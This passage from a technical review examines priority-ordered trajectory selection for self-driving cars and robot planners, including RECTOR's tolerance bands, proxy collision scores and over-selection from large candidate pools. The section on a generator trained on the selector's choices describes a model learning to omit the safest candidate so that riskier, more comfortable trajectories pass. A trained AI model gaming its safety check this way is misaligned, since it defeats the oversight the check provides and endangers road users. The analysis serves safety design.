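| Safety | 5 | Overlap with another road user, side clearance | 5.77 |
| Legal | 7 | Speed limit, red lights | 5.67 |
| Road | 2 | Keeping to the lane | 5.67 |
| Comfort | 14 | Hard braking, gap to the vehicle ahead | 2.84 |

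For each rule, RECTOR computes a raw violation V, usually by adding up the breach over the trajectory's fifty time steps. The rule on side clearance from other vehicles, for example, adds up

max(0, 0.5 m − distance)

over all steps. RECTOR then converts V into a number between 0 and 1,

1 − exp(−κV),

where κ is 2 for most rules and 3 for those about signals, stop signs and crosswalks. The tier score is the average of these numbers over all the rules in the tier, and a rule that does not apply to the scene counts as zero. Four rules, including right of way and construction zones, have no formula for V, so breaking them never affects the choice.

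The selector then filters the pool by relative slack, one tier at a time, with ε = 0.001 for every tier. If several candidates remain after the last tier, it picks the one with the highest confidence.

The priority order applies only between tiers. Within a tier, RECTOR weights the rules equally and averages them, so a trajectory with a collision can score better than one with several smaller breaches. Suppose one trajectory scrapes along another vehicle and breaks the rules on overlap and side clearance as badly as possible, for a Safety score of 0.4. A second touches nothing but follows a little too closely, passes a car at 40 cm and clips an occupied crosswalk. If all three breaches last long enough to count almost fully, its score is close to 0.6, and RECTOR picks the trajectory with the collision because its score is lower. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues avoid this by giving collisions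 their own rank.

### Results on recorded traffic

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the selector on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic from American cities. They took 12,800 scenes in which two road users interact and planned for each of several road users in turn, which gave 43,219 instances. All three selection methods chose from the same candidates:

| Selection by | Safety violations | Legal violations | Safety or Legal | Any rule | Average distance from the recorded path |
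|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 27.94% | 0.82% | 28.58% | 40.32% | 2.95 m |
| Weighted sum | 19.79% | 0.76% | 20.42% | 32.41% | 2.37 m |
| RECTOR | 19.79% | 0.76% | 20.42% | 32.41% | 2.88 m |

Checking the rules reduces Safety and Legal violations by about 8 percentage points. But the same formulas are used to choose the trajectory and to score it, except for the four rules that have no formula. The improvement is therefore in the proxy, and the team did not run the dataset's full rule evaluator on the chosen trajectories. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because the recorded human drivers broke a Legal rule in 12.8% of cases under the same rules, and a model trained largely to imitate recorded driving might be expected to do so about as often.

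The weighted sum matched RECTOR on nearly every violation rate, even though it weighted all rules equally instead of using the steep weights that preserve a priority order. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of conflicts between tiers, which occurred in only 171 instances (0.40%). In the rest, either the candidates tied or one was at least as good as the others on every tier, so any sum with positive weights would favour it too. Even if the two methods had disagreed about safety in all 171, their violation rates would have differed by at most 0.40 percentage points. The team also tried 250 sets of weights, and the worst chose only ten more unsafe trajectories.

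The dataset is therefore a poor test of priority order. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two planning methods that both follow a priority order on 150 scenes from the same dataset. With a tolerance of 0.001 per rule, the methods tie in 117 scenes. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their guarantee is a separate, structural property, because someone can always change the weights in a weighted sum so that comfort outweighs safety. They are right about that, but they also prove that steep enough weights, fixed in advance, keep the order for every gap of at least 0.001.

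The weighted sum also chose trajectories about half a metre closer to the driver's actual path than RECTOR did. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute this to ties, which RECTOR breaks by the model's confidence and the weighted sum breaks by taking the candidate listed first. If they are right, choosing by confidence matched the driver's path less closely than choosing by arbitrary list order, and RECTOR uses confidence whenever the rules leave more than one candidate.

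In another test, the team added a candidate that broke a Safety rule and gave it the highest confidence. Selection by confidence therefore picked it every time. RECTOR and the weighted sum each rejected it in about 96% of cases, so the protection came from checking the rules, not from ranking them. The test also depended on violations that the formulas could detect, since a selector cannot reject a candidate for a collision that its collision score misses.

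### Deciding which rules apply

In the main test, RECTOR was told which rules applied to each scene, information a car on the road would not have. Hajieghrary and colleagues had trained a network with 3.33 million parameters to predict this. With the network's predictions, 20.69% of RECTOR's choices broke a Safety or Legal rule, slightly more than the 20.53% when every rule was applied all the time. The researchers now recommend keeping all Safety and Legal rules switched on.

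The same network shows how a score can improve while driving does not. When the team also used the network's predictions to count violations, RECTOR's Legal violation rate was 0.00%, because the network had switched off the Legal rules. Its Safety violation rate was 56.07%, because the network applied Safety rules where they did not belong.

### The width of the band in metres

An ε of 0.001 sounds strict, but its meaning depends on the formula that turns V into a score. The Safety score averages five rules, so a difference of 0.001 in the average corresponds to 0.005 on a single rule. If two candidates differ only on one rule with κ = 2, they tie when

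exp(−2V₁) − exp(−2V₂) ≤ 0.005,

where V₁ is the smaller violation. A candidate with no violation therefore ties with any candidate whose V is below about 0.0025. At the other end, exp(−2V) falls to 0.005 at a V of about 2.65. Beyond that point the score has so little room left to rise that all violations tie, however severe.

For side clearance, a V of 0.0025 means being 2.5 millimetres too close for a tenth of a second. A band this size is far too narrow to absorb sensor noise. Hajieghrary and colleagues shifted other road users by 10 to 50 cm in their robustness tests, and even a 10 cm error in one step is forty times the band. Noise will therefore often determine which candidate is chosen when candidates are close to the clearance limit.

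A V of 2.65 means being 5.3 cm too close for the full five seconds. Suppose two trajectories each run alongside another vehicle for five seconds, the first at a distance of 44 cm and the second at 5 cm. Their violations are 3.0 and 22.5, but their Safety scores differ by only 0.0005, so RECTOR treats them as equally safe. If they also tie on the Legal and Road tiers and the second is more comfortable, RECTOR chooses the second.

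The band is thus far too narrow for small violations and has no upper limit for large ones. Changing ε moves both ends:

| ε | Ties with full compliance below | All violations tie above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | V = 0.00025 | V = 3.80 |
| 0.001 | V = 0.0025 | V = 2.65 |
| 0.01 | V = 0.026 | V = 1.50 |

Changing ε a hundredfold moves the upper end only from 3.80 to 1.50. Even a tolerance of zero would not remove it, because RECTOR computes with 32-bit numbers, and the score rounds to exactly 1 once V reaches about 8.7. A smaller κ would be the better remedy. With κ = 0.02 and ε still at 0.001, the band at the lower end would be 5 millimetres for the full five seconds. The trajectories at 44 cm and 5 cm would then differ by about 0.06 on the Safety score, and RECTOR would choose the one that stayed farther away.

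Hajieghrary and colleagues checked ε at 0.0001 and 0.01, and report that the order of the three selection methods did not change. This is a weak test of the band, because nobody would expect such small changes to stop rule checking from beating confidence. The violation rates also count a trajectory as unsafe whether it is 6 cm or 45 cm too close, so they do not reflect the loss of severity at the upper end.

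The physical meaning of the scores is also uncertain because the paper gives conflicting definitions of some rules. Its rule catalogue sets the speed margin at 5 mph, as in the earlier example of a rule margin, but its appendix sets it at 1 m/s, or about 2.2 mph. A car that drives 2 m/s over the limit for five seconds has a speed violation of zero under the first definition but a V of 50 under the second, far into the range where RECTOR can no longer distinguish between violations. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, the catalogue gives a threshold of 2 metres and the appendix gives two seconds of travel, which is 40 metres at 72 km/h. The limits on comfortable braking also differ, at 4.0 and 1.5 m/s². Any of these discrepancies matters far more than changing ε from 0.001 to 0.01.

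### How many scenes have no safe candidate

RECTOR's safety depends on how often the model generates a safe trajectory. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that 96.8% of instances have at least one candidate with a Safety score of zero. If that is right, RECTOR should break a Safety rule in little more than the remaining 3.2% of instances, because Safety comes first and the tolerance is tiny, but it breaks one in 19.79%.

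The tolerance cannot explain the difference. For it to do so, the chosen trajectory would need a Safety score above zero but no higher than 0.001, despite a perfect candidate being available, in more than 16% of instances. The paper's own results rule this out. With all rules switched on, 19.88% of choices broke a Safety rule, and the team attributes 99.53% of these violations to pools without a compliant candidate. That is 19.8% of all instances, about six times the 3.2% figure.

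The two figures cannot both be correct for the same rules and candidates. The higher one fits the measured violations, so the lower one probably comes from a different setting or definition. The difference would matter in use, because RECTOR raises a warning whenever its chosen trajectory has a Safety score above zero, and the car could then brake or request a new plan. The warning would occur in about one scene in thirty at 3.2% and one in five at 19.8%.

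If the higher figure is right, RECTOR already selects a compliant trajectory from nearly every pool that has one. Better selection would improve almost nothing on these candidates, so further progress would have to come from the model that proposes the candidates.

In the remaining fifth of the pools, where every candidate is unsafe, the selector should choose the least dangerous option, but it may rarely distinguish that option from the others. On average, the Safety tier eliminates only 0.23 of the six candidates, and at least 0.08 of this comes from pools where RECTOR replaced an unsafe favourite with a safe alternative. If the averages come from the same setting as the violation rates, the Safety tier eliminates an average of at most about 0.75 candidates from a pool where all six are unsafe, and the other five or so tie. Some of those candidates may be nearly identical, but the formula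 would also produce ties when all violations are large.

### Collisions that the score misses

The collision formula adds up how far the car's outline overlaps those of other road users. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared their formulas with the dataset's full rule evaluator on 1,000 scenes. The collision formula produced no false alarms, but it missed 80.7% of the cases flagged by the full evaluator, which counts a broader class of contact. Other Safety formulas had different weaknesses. Across the six candidates in a scene, the side-clearance formula's severity scores had a rank correlation of −0.38 with the full evaluator's, so the formula tended to put the worse candidates first.

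The team answer that severity on single rules matters less than whether the formulas rank pairs of candidates correctly. On the ten rules where the scores varied, the formulas ranked pairs correctly 87.5% of the time, and for collisions 80% of the time. But these figures are averages over ordinary candidates, and the selector favours candidates that score well, including dangerous ones whose scores don't reflect the danger.

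A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of candidates would be unsafe by the full evaluator's standard, and that the Safety score misses 80.7% of these, independently of one another. Each candidate then has a probability of 0.0807 of being unsafe and looking safe. The probability that a pool of *n* contains at least one such candidate is

1 − (1 − 0.0807)ⁿ.

This probability is about 40% for six candidates and 99% for sixty. If missed candidates always rank first on the lower tiers, the selector chooses one with the same probability.

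The result depends heavily on the assumption about the lower tiers. If missed candidates were no more comfortable than others, the selector would choose one about 8% of the time, whatever the size of the pool. The true rate for RECTOR probably lies between these values. A trajectory that brushes past another car instead of braking for it is often smoother, which makes the assumption plausible in conflicts. But the clearance rules may catch some collisions that the overlap rule misses, and candidates from one model tend to share their faults, so a larger pool adds fewer new errors than the formula predicts.

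Experiments with much larger pools support the same conclusion. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) added 960 candidates to the 64 best proposals from each of six driving planners. They rated trajectories with a benchmark score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. For all six planners, the best trajectory in the larger pool scored higher than before, by 0.22 to 1.47 points, but the one that a learned scorer picked scored lower, by 1.49 to 1.89 points. The larger pool contained better options but also more candidates that the scorer overrated, and the overrating had the stronger effect.

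Rao and colleagues undid most of the damage by ranking each candidate on the lower of two scorers' predicted gains. The chosen trajectories were 1.45 to 2.34 points better than those a single scorer picked. This works to the extent that the scorers make different mistakes. In the calculation above, a second collision check that also missed 80.7% of cases, independently of the first, would lower the risk with six candidates only from 40% to 33%. A check that missed 5% would lower it to 3%.

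Training the scorer better also helps, though the gains so far are modest. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), a scorer picked a trajectory that hit something or left the road in 3.70% of 12,146 scenes. Specially designed training samples reduced this to 3.35%.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tried pools of 8 and 12 candidates and found no systematic improvement in compliance. They recommend running the full evaluator on the chosen trajectory before anyone relies on it. This takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 7.3 for all of RECTOR, so it is fast enough to be practical. In a moving car, though, the evaluator would have to use predictions of what other road users will do.

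### A generator that leaves out the safest candidate

So far, the model has proposed candidates without regard to how the selector chooses among them. A developer might instead train the model, here called the generator, on the selector's choices so that it learns to propose trajectories that do well. With relative slack, this training can reward the generator for leaving out the safest candidate. Hajieghrary and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is an inference from how the selector works.

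Suppose a van blocks part of the lane and the generator can propose two trajectories. Trajectory A brakes hard and stops. It has a Safety score of 0 but badly breaks three of the fourteen Comfort rules, giving it a Comfort score of 0.21. Trajectory B passes 5 cm from the van, with a Safety score of 0.20 and a Comfort score of 0. The developer relies on the selector to enforce safety and rewards the generator for the comfort of the chosen trajectory.

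When both trajectories are in the pool, the selector eliminates B and the generator receives A's poor comfort score. If the generator stops proposing A, the lowest Safety score in the pool becomes 0.20, so B passes the filter with a loss of zero and the generator receives a perfect comfort score. Any change to the network that makes A rarer raises the average reward, so training will favour it.

The band gives no protection here, because relative slack compares a candidate's safety only with that of the pool. The generator can reduce safety by 200 times ε in a single step, and every choice still passes the selector's test.

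The problem disappears if the reward also counts the Safety score itself, with enough weight. RECTOR's training does include a rule term, the average over the six candidates of

Safety score + Legal score + Road score + Comfort score.

This term usually encourages safer proposals because it penalises violations directly. But it gives the four tiers equal weight, so it does not reflect the priority order that the selector enforces. In the example, A totals 0.21 across the tiers and B totals 0.20, so replacing A with a second copy of B would slightly reduce the penalty. The effect on RECTOR is probably small, because the term has a weight of 1 and the main imitation term has a weight of 20, but nobody has measured it. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that they did not isolate the rule term's contribution, and they compared all three selection methods on candidates from the same trained model.

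In the closest experiment, *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of 64 trajectories using a learned scorer. When the generator and scorer were updated together instead of alternately, the benchmark score fell from about 94 to below 10. *CLOVER* attributes this to optimising the generator against an imperfect scorer that was itself changing. The version that worked first corrects the scorer against the true evaluator on the generator's current proposals, then moves the generator a little towards the proposals that the scorer rates highly, and repeats the two steps.

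This careful version raised the average score of the chosen trajectory from 94.13 to 94.48, but the average score of the best trajectory in the pool fell from 99.76 to 99.39. The proposals also became less varied, although the pool improved overall, with about half as many very poor proposals. Training on a scorer's preferences can therefore improve the choice while making the best available option worse. The score is a combined driving score rather than a safety score, so these results do not show that the generator dropped the safest candidate.

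Ang and colleagues also prove that such training increases the share of good proposals if that share is higher among the scorer's picks than in the whole pool, and if each update is small and accurate enough. In their data, 35% of all proposals had a perfect score, compared with 70% of those the scorer rated at 0.95 or higher. The theorem concerns only the share of good proposals, so a pool could lose its safest candidate even when the theorem holds.

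One part of their method works against such a loss by requiring the generator to keep covering every proposal that no other proposal beats on all the predicted sub-scores. This group includes the proposal with the best predicted safety, unless another one matches it on safety and is better on another sub-score. When the team instead trained the generator only on the proposals with the highest total score, its proposals were less varied and the benchmark score was 93.9, compared with 94.5.

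A designer who uses relative slack can also give every pool a candidate that the generator does not control, such as braking within the lane. If this candidate has a Safety score of S_F, the chosen trajectory can score at most S_F + ε, whatever the generator proposes or leaves out. An absolute threshold on the Safety score would also remove the reward for leaving out safer candidates, if the planner rejects the pool when no candidate meets the threshold.

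### One choice and a whole drive

All of RECTOR's selection results are open-loop, which means the car never carries out the chosen trajectory and other road users never react to it. The team did connect RECTOR to a driving simulator, but the generator in that run returned six nearly identical copies of the recorded trajectory. All three selection methods therefore made the same choices, and the run showed only that the software worked.

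*AlpaSafe* (2026) goes further by judging eight fixed candidates on their simulated outcomes. Its learned selector picked the best candidate 11 percentage points more often than random choice did. But it too made only one choice per scene, so it was never tested in situations created by its own earlier choices.

Different errors appear when a planner chooses repeatedly. *Lexicographic Descent* includes runs in which the car replans every tenth of a second while other vehicles follow their recorded movements. In two of the 150 scenes, a planner that optimised one rule after another got stuck on a poor solution for keeping to its lane. The car left the road and stopped, and optimising the lower-ranked rules could not correct this.

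RECTOR starts each choice with a new pool of candidates and a new allowance of 0.001, and keeps no record of what it gave up in earlier choices. If it replanned every two seconds, as it did in the simulator run, it would make 300 choices in ten minutes. A bigger concern than the small allowance is that an early choice could bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Every later pool might then contain only unsafe candidates, and the selector would measure its allowance from the best of those.

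## Searching for trajectories and steering robot policies under ordered constraints

RECTOR can only return one of the six trajectories its model proposes. A search-based planner can score thousands and use the best ones to decide where to search next. This also gives it more chances to find a trajectory that looks safe only because its score is wrong.

### Resampling around the best plans

Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, build a priority order into a standard search procedure. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random plans, keeps the best few as "elites", and draws the next batch from a normal distribution fitted to them. Their version, TierCEM, differs in how it picks the elites. Each constraint has a margin, which is positive if a plan satisfies it. In every round, TierCEM:

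1. removes the plans that break the most important constraint, then those that break the second, and so on;
2. picks the plans with the largest margin on the least important constraint, if any plan satisfies them all;
3. otherwise stops at the first constraint that no remaining plan satisfies, and picks the plans that break it least.

The tolerance is an absolute threshold at a margin of zero, so a plan that clears an obstacle by a millimetre ties with one that clears it by a metre, unless obstacle clearance is the lowest priority. Because the threshold is fixed, it does not drift over repeated rounds.

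In the first test, a point had to leave its lane or cross a round obstacle to reach the goal. The team ranked progress first and tried both orders of the lane and obstacle constraints, with 20 runs per order. TierCEM reached the goal in all 40 runs and never broke the higher-ranked of these two constraints. A weighted sum with equal weights broke it in 31 runs. Weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 matched TierCEM, but a ratio of 2.5 to 1 failed in 16 runs. Constrained cross-entropy, an older method that looks for plans satisfying every constraint before it considers the task, broke neither constraint but never reached the goal.

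### Exact and learned predictions

The second test used Push-T, a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The tool had to stay in a lane and out of a forbidden disk that blocked most of it. The planner first used the simulator's exact state. It then used a learned world model, which predicts future camera images in compressed form, and a small network that estimates the probability of a violation from each prediction. The violation rates below come from the simulator's true state in both cases, as averages over 20 runs:

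| Planner | Predictions | Distance from target (pixels) | Time in the disk | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, disk ranked above lane | exact | 20.6 | 0.5% | 64.8% |
| TierCEM, disk ranked above lane | learned | 58.0 | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane ranked above disk | exact | 22.3 | 44.0% | 10.3% |
| TierCEM, lane ranked above disk | learned | 45.3 | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| Constrained cross-entropy | exact | 21.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
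| Constrained cross-entropy | learned | 105.1 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

With exact predictions, constrained cross-entropy obeyed both constraints and brought the block about as close to the target as TierCEM did, so TierCEM didn't need to leave the lane, as it did for most of the run. A likely reason is that progress ranked first, so every short plan had to bring the block closer, even when a pause or detour would have kept the tool in the lane. The priority order was more useful when the target was farther away. At the greatest distance, TierCEM's final error was 31 pixels, compared with 88 for constrained cross-entropy.

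With learned predictions, time in the disk rose from 0.5% to 10.4% when avoiding it had the higher priority. The learned test also drew fewer plans per round, so prediction errors may not explain the whole increase. The tolerance may also contribute. The planner counts a constraint as satisfied if the predicted probability of a violation stays below 50% at every step, so a plan with a 45% chance of entering the disk ties with one that has a 1% chance. The search then maximises the margin on the lane, which favours plans that use up the tolerance on the disk whenever doing so improves that margin.

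Different kinds of error also cause different failures. In a separate test with five runs per setting, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added random noise to the exact distances, and the planner became so cautious that it never reached the goal. When they instead gave it a model with an 80% error in speed, it reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs. A planner with the wrong speed checks a path that the robot will not follow, even if its distances are accurate.

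A priority order also helps little if the robot is already moving too fast to follow it. In one variant, the moving body had momentum and the planner ranked avoiding the obstacle above staying in the lane. The body went round the obstacle when it had enough distance to stop. When it started at a speed of 2.0 with the obstacle 1.6 units away, it needed 1.67 units to stop and went through the edge of the obstacle.

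### Steering a policy as it generates a movement

A generative robot policy starts with random noise and refines it, step by step, into a movement like those it was trained on. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its movements as it generates them, or just afterwards. The feasibility cost *g*, which covers, for example, kerbs that a delivery robot cannot climb, takes priority over the preference cost *f*, which covers behaviour such as driving across lawns.

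Ordinary gradient descent on *f* would follow ∇f alone. Jia and How's method moves the path along

−(∇f + λ∇g),

where

λ = max( (φ − ∇f · ∇g) / |∇g|², 0 )

and

φ = min( αg, β|∇g|² ).

Here φ is the rate at which *g* must fall, and it is zero once *g* is zero. If a step that improves the preference already reduces *g* fast enough, λ is zero and the method leaves the step unchanged. Otherwise, λ adds the smallest correction that achieves the required rate.

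Suppose ∇f is (1, 0), ∇g is (−0.6, 0.8), *g* is 0.2, and α and β are both 1. A step along −∇f would raise *g* at a rate of 0.6. But *g* must fall at a rate φ of 0.2, so λ is 0.8 and the corrected direction is −(0.52, 0.64). The preference cost now falls at a rate of 0.52 instead of 1, and the feasibility cost falls at 0.2. As with Tercan and Prabhu's cones, these rates hold only for very small steps, because the costs can curve.

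After steering, a selector filters 16 candidates by relative slack, as RECTOR does. In the delivery test it allows slack of 0.1 on feasibility, 0.05 on preference and 1.5 metres on progress. The steering has no such tolerance, so any deliberate loss of feasibility comes from the selector.

The delivery test had 60 door-to-door trips in a simulated town, and Jia and How ran each method three times. Every trip had a feasible route on pavement, but 55 of the straight-line routes crossed a lawn and 43 crossed a step at least 10 cm high. These are the averages:

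| Method | Successful trips | Lawn driven per trip | Trips stuck at a high step | Distance driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Selection without steering | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum with most successes | 51.0 | 6.58 m | 6.0 | 27.5 m |
| Steering and selection in priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

Steering improved both costs but made routes longer. Selection without steering had a smaller effect because it could only choose from the policy's own proposals. In three of the 180 trips, however, the robot moved into an area that looked good locally and then could not get back onto the pavement. Each movement complied with the costs, but neither cost measured whether the robot could still reach its goal afterwards.

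On simulated tasks with a robot arm, steering raised success from 72% to 81% and reduced the largest feasibility violation from 0.213 to 0.066. A tuned weighted sum did about as well. Jia and How expected this, since the costs vary less between short arm movements than between delivery trips of different lengths. A weighted sum can still be sensitive to the choice of weights. In a simple example where walls ranked above lawns, weights of 30 and 3 avoided all wall collisions, but weights of 30 and 10 led to collisions in 189 of 200 runs.

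### Choosing a safer behaviour, then repairing the path

Gradient steering mostly makes small changes to the initial path, so the robot may get stuck if a new obstacle blocks the whole route. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) first changes the general route and then repairs its details.

Their generator has a behaviour latent, a short list of numbers that determines which kind of path it produces, such as one passing above or below an obstacle. Small changes to these numbers usually change the path only slightly. In the first stage, the planner decodes the latent into a path, measures how far the path's worst waypoint is from meeting the safety condition, and adjusts the latent to improve that margin. The update has the same form as Jia and How's. By default, it moves the latent towards the centre of the familiar latents, and it adds the smallest correction that makes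 the safety margin improve at the required rate.

The second stage moves individual waypoints until they satisfy the control barrier condition b(x) ≥ δ, where *b* is positive outside the unsafe areas and δ is the buffer. Safety therefore ranks above staying close to the generated path, but there are no further priority levels.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on point navigation, a maze, and planning for the end of a robot arm. They added new obstacles that the generator had not seen in training. For the third set of obstacles, the percentages of safe paths and of paths that reached the goal were:

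| Method | Navigation: safe / reached | Arm: safe / reached | Maze: safe / reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair alone | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 53 |
| Latent steering alone | 10 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 95 |
| Safest of 64 random latents, then repair | 100 / 0 | 100 / 36 | 98 / 0 |
| Plain gradient ascent on safety, then repair | 100 / 76 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 68 |
| Latent steering, then repair | 100 / 82 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 93 |

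Latent steering left most paths slightly inside the buffer or an obstacle, so nearly all the measured safety came from the final repair. Steering helped by finding a route that the repair could fix without losing the goal. Plain gradient ascent raised the margin further even when it was already improving fast enough, and fewer paths reached the goal.

The safety figures apply to the planned path. They do not cover the arm's deviations from that path or collisions with the rest of its body, and Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee excludes both.

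### A search tree that keeps several options

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXSST, a planner that uses known equations of motion rather than a learned model. LEXSST grows a tree of states that the robot can reach by picking a state in the tree, applying a random control for a random time, and adding the resulting state if the robot hits nothing on the way.

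LEXSST builds on an older planner that keeps only the lowest-cost state in each small neighbourhood. LEXSST keeps several states, provided each has a first cost within ε of the lowest in the neighbourhood and no other state beats it on both costs. It applies the same filter to complete paths and returns the remaining path with the lowest second cost. Each cost covers the whole path from the start, so the robot cannot use the allowance again at every step, as it can when each action has its own slack.

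With two costs, the first cost of the final path can exceed the optimum by at most ε plus the planner's own approximation error. The guarantee fails with three or more costs, for the same reason it fails for Skalse and colleagues' learning agent. Slack on the first cost can tighten the filter on the second, which leaves the third without any limit.

The proof also requires ε to exceed a value that depends on how coarsely the tree covers the space, because a coarse tree may contain no path close enough to the optimum. A narrower band therefore needs a finer and slower search.

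In the tests, the first cost was 100 minus the smallest distance to an obstacle, and the second was path length. The proofs assume that a path's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts, but the first cost does not add up this way. If the first half of a path comes within 20 units of an obstacle and the second half within 10, their costs are 80 and 90, but the cost of the whole path is 90, not 170. The evidence for obstacle clearance therefore comes from the experiments, not the proofs.

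Razzaq and colleagues ran each method 100 times. In one workspace, the robot could take an upper corridor with slightly more clearance or a lower one with a shorter path. LEXSST consistently took the upper corridor and found short paths through it. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.01 on length produced paths of widely varying length. With a weight of 0.05, it favoured the lower corridor.

### Whether more search brought more violations

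None of these experiments used a physical robot. They also differ in how they scored safety and where they measured it:

| Method | How it scored safety | Where the team measured safety | Violations with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | Exact distances or a learned model | In the simulator | No increase with exact distances |
| Jia and How | Maps of the scene and predicted movements | In the simulator | Success fell at the largest step size |
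| Latent Barrier Steering | Known obstacle shapes | On the planned path | No clear trend |
| LEXSST | Known obstacles and dynamics | In the planner's own model | No increase reported |

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues varied the number of plans per round from 600 to 4,800 in the exact navigation task, with five runs for each priority order. TierCEM never broke the higher-ranked constraint. This is weak reassurance because TierCEM also never reached the goal with 2,400 or 4,800 plans, and a planner that stays put has little opportunity to break a constraint.

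They also varied the search that used learned predictions, in a version of Push-T where one movement could satisfy every constraint. They kept the number of rounds at 30 and raised the share that used the priority filter from none to all. Time in the forbidden disk fell from 12.0% to 9.6%, and time outside the workspace fell from 41.0% to 20.9%. Using the filter in more rounds therefore helped, with the total amount of search unchanged.

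Jia and How varied the size of the steering steps in a task where a robot arm had to carry a rod between six obstacles, and any contact ended the run. All runs succeeded at step sizes of 8 and 16. At 32, success fell to 75%, below the 92.7% of the policy without steering. This is probably because the protection holds only for small steps. The feasibility cost also acts only within 2 cm of an obstacle, so a large step can start where *g* is flat and end too close. The weighted sum, with the weight that worked best at small steps, fell further, to 55.6%.

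Latent Barrier Steering's comparison with random latents gives some evidence about how larger pools affect safety. In two of the domains, every final path was safe with 1, 4, 16 and 64 latents. In the maze, the safe shares were 100%, 90%, 100% and 98%, respectively. The final repair corrected the chosen path against known obstacle shapes, which left few scoring errors for the search to exploit.

LEXSST improved both clearance and path length as it searched longer, and clearance ended within the tolerance. Again, the planner had an exact model of the obstacles and dynamics. None of these tests isolated the risky case, in which an imperfect learned model scores a growing number of candidates.

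### A buffer for one plan and for a thousand

Suppose a planner predicts each plan's clearance from an obstacle with a normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation σ. To allow for the error, it accepts only plans with a predicted clearance of at least 2.33σ. If σ is 10 cm, this buffer is 23.3 cm. For a single plan fixed in advance, there is a 1% chance that the prediction is too high by more than the buffer.

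Now suppose the planner generates 1,000 plans with independent errors and chooses the one with the largest predicted clearance. If all the plans have the same true clearance, it chooses the one whose clearance is most overestimated. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24σ, or 32.4 cm. If every plan would actually cut 5 cm into the obstacle, the chosen plan would have an average predicted clearance of 27.4 cm and would pass the test about 90% of the time.

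| Independent plans | Average of the largest error | Chance that it exceeds 2.33σ | Buffer needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 2.33σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10% | 3.09σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 63% | 3.72σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 99.996% | 4.26σ |

In its navigation test, TierCEM scored 12,000 plans each time it replanned, in ten rounds of 1,200.

This can happen even if the planner doesn't rank plans by clearance. Suppose all 1,000 plans would just touch the obstacle and are more comfortable than any safe plan. About ten of them will have errors large enough to pass the buffer, and a planner that ranks accepted plans by comfort will pick one of those.

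The effect is weaker if the plans share most of their error, because a shared error doesn't favour one plan over another. If 90% of the error's variance is common to all plans, the chosen plan's error averages about 1.0σ and exceeds the buffer about 9% of the time. Real differences in clearance also weaken the effect. If true clearances vary three times as much as the errors, a high prediction usually comes mostly from real distance, and the chosen plan's error again averages about 1.0σ.

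Checking many steps of each plan has the opposite effect, because underestimating the clearance at one step is enough to reject a plan. Suppose each plan is equally close to the obstacle at eight steps, with independent errors, and the planner uses the worst predicted clearance. The largest overestimate among 1,000 plans then averages only about 0.3σ. This may explain why random noise made TierCEM cautious. The full 3.24σ applies if a single step determines whether the plan is safe, or if the same error affects every step.

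### Making the buffer hold

A second check of the chosen plan removes the advantage that selection gave it, provided the second check's error is independent of the first. If the two errors are also the same size, a plan that would just touch the obstacle passes a 2.33σ buffer only 1% of the time. Running the same network again on the same input would repeat the first error. The planner also needs a fallback, such as braking, for when the plan fails the check, because submitting new plans until one passes would again select for favourable errors.

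A known limit on the error is stronger, because it holds however many plans the search tries. Zhang and colleagues give such a limit for the gaps between waypoints. If the waypoints are at most ℓ apart, and *b* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then a buffer of

δ ≥ Lℓ/2

at every waypoint keeps the straight lines between them safe, because no point on a line is farther than ℓ/2 from the nearer waypoint. If *b* is the distance to an obstacle and the waypoints are 20 cm apart, the buffer must be 10 cm. This covers only the error from checking separate points. A robot that drifts from its path needs an additional allowance.

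Jia and How had to estimate their buffer from data. For the robot arm, the obvious way of predicting movement gave a typical distance of 315 mm when the arm moved 98 mm. A correction reduced the typical error at the end of the movement to 19 mm, and they widened the safety margins by the 90th percentile of the remaining error. Up to a tenth of ordinary errors exceed that allowance. If a tenth of the candidates had errors that large that made them look safer than they were, independently of one another, a pool of 16 would contain at least one such candidate 81% of the time. The arm's candidates probably share much of their error, which would lower this figure.

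Designers can also restrict where the planner searches. Zhang and colleagues keep the latent within a region around those used in training, where the generator is more likely to behave predictably. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tried a similar restriction in what they describe as an exploratory test, using the version of Push-T where the constraints did not conflict. They gave top priority to a detector that rejects predicted states unlike the safe ones in its training data. Time in the forbidden disk fell from 9.6% to 7.6%, time outside the workspace fell from 20.9% to 19.3%, and the block ended slightly closer to its target.

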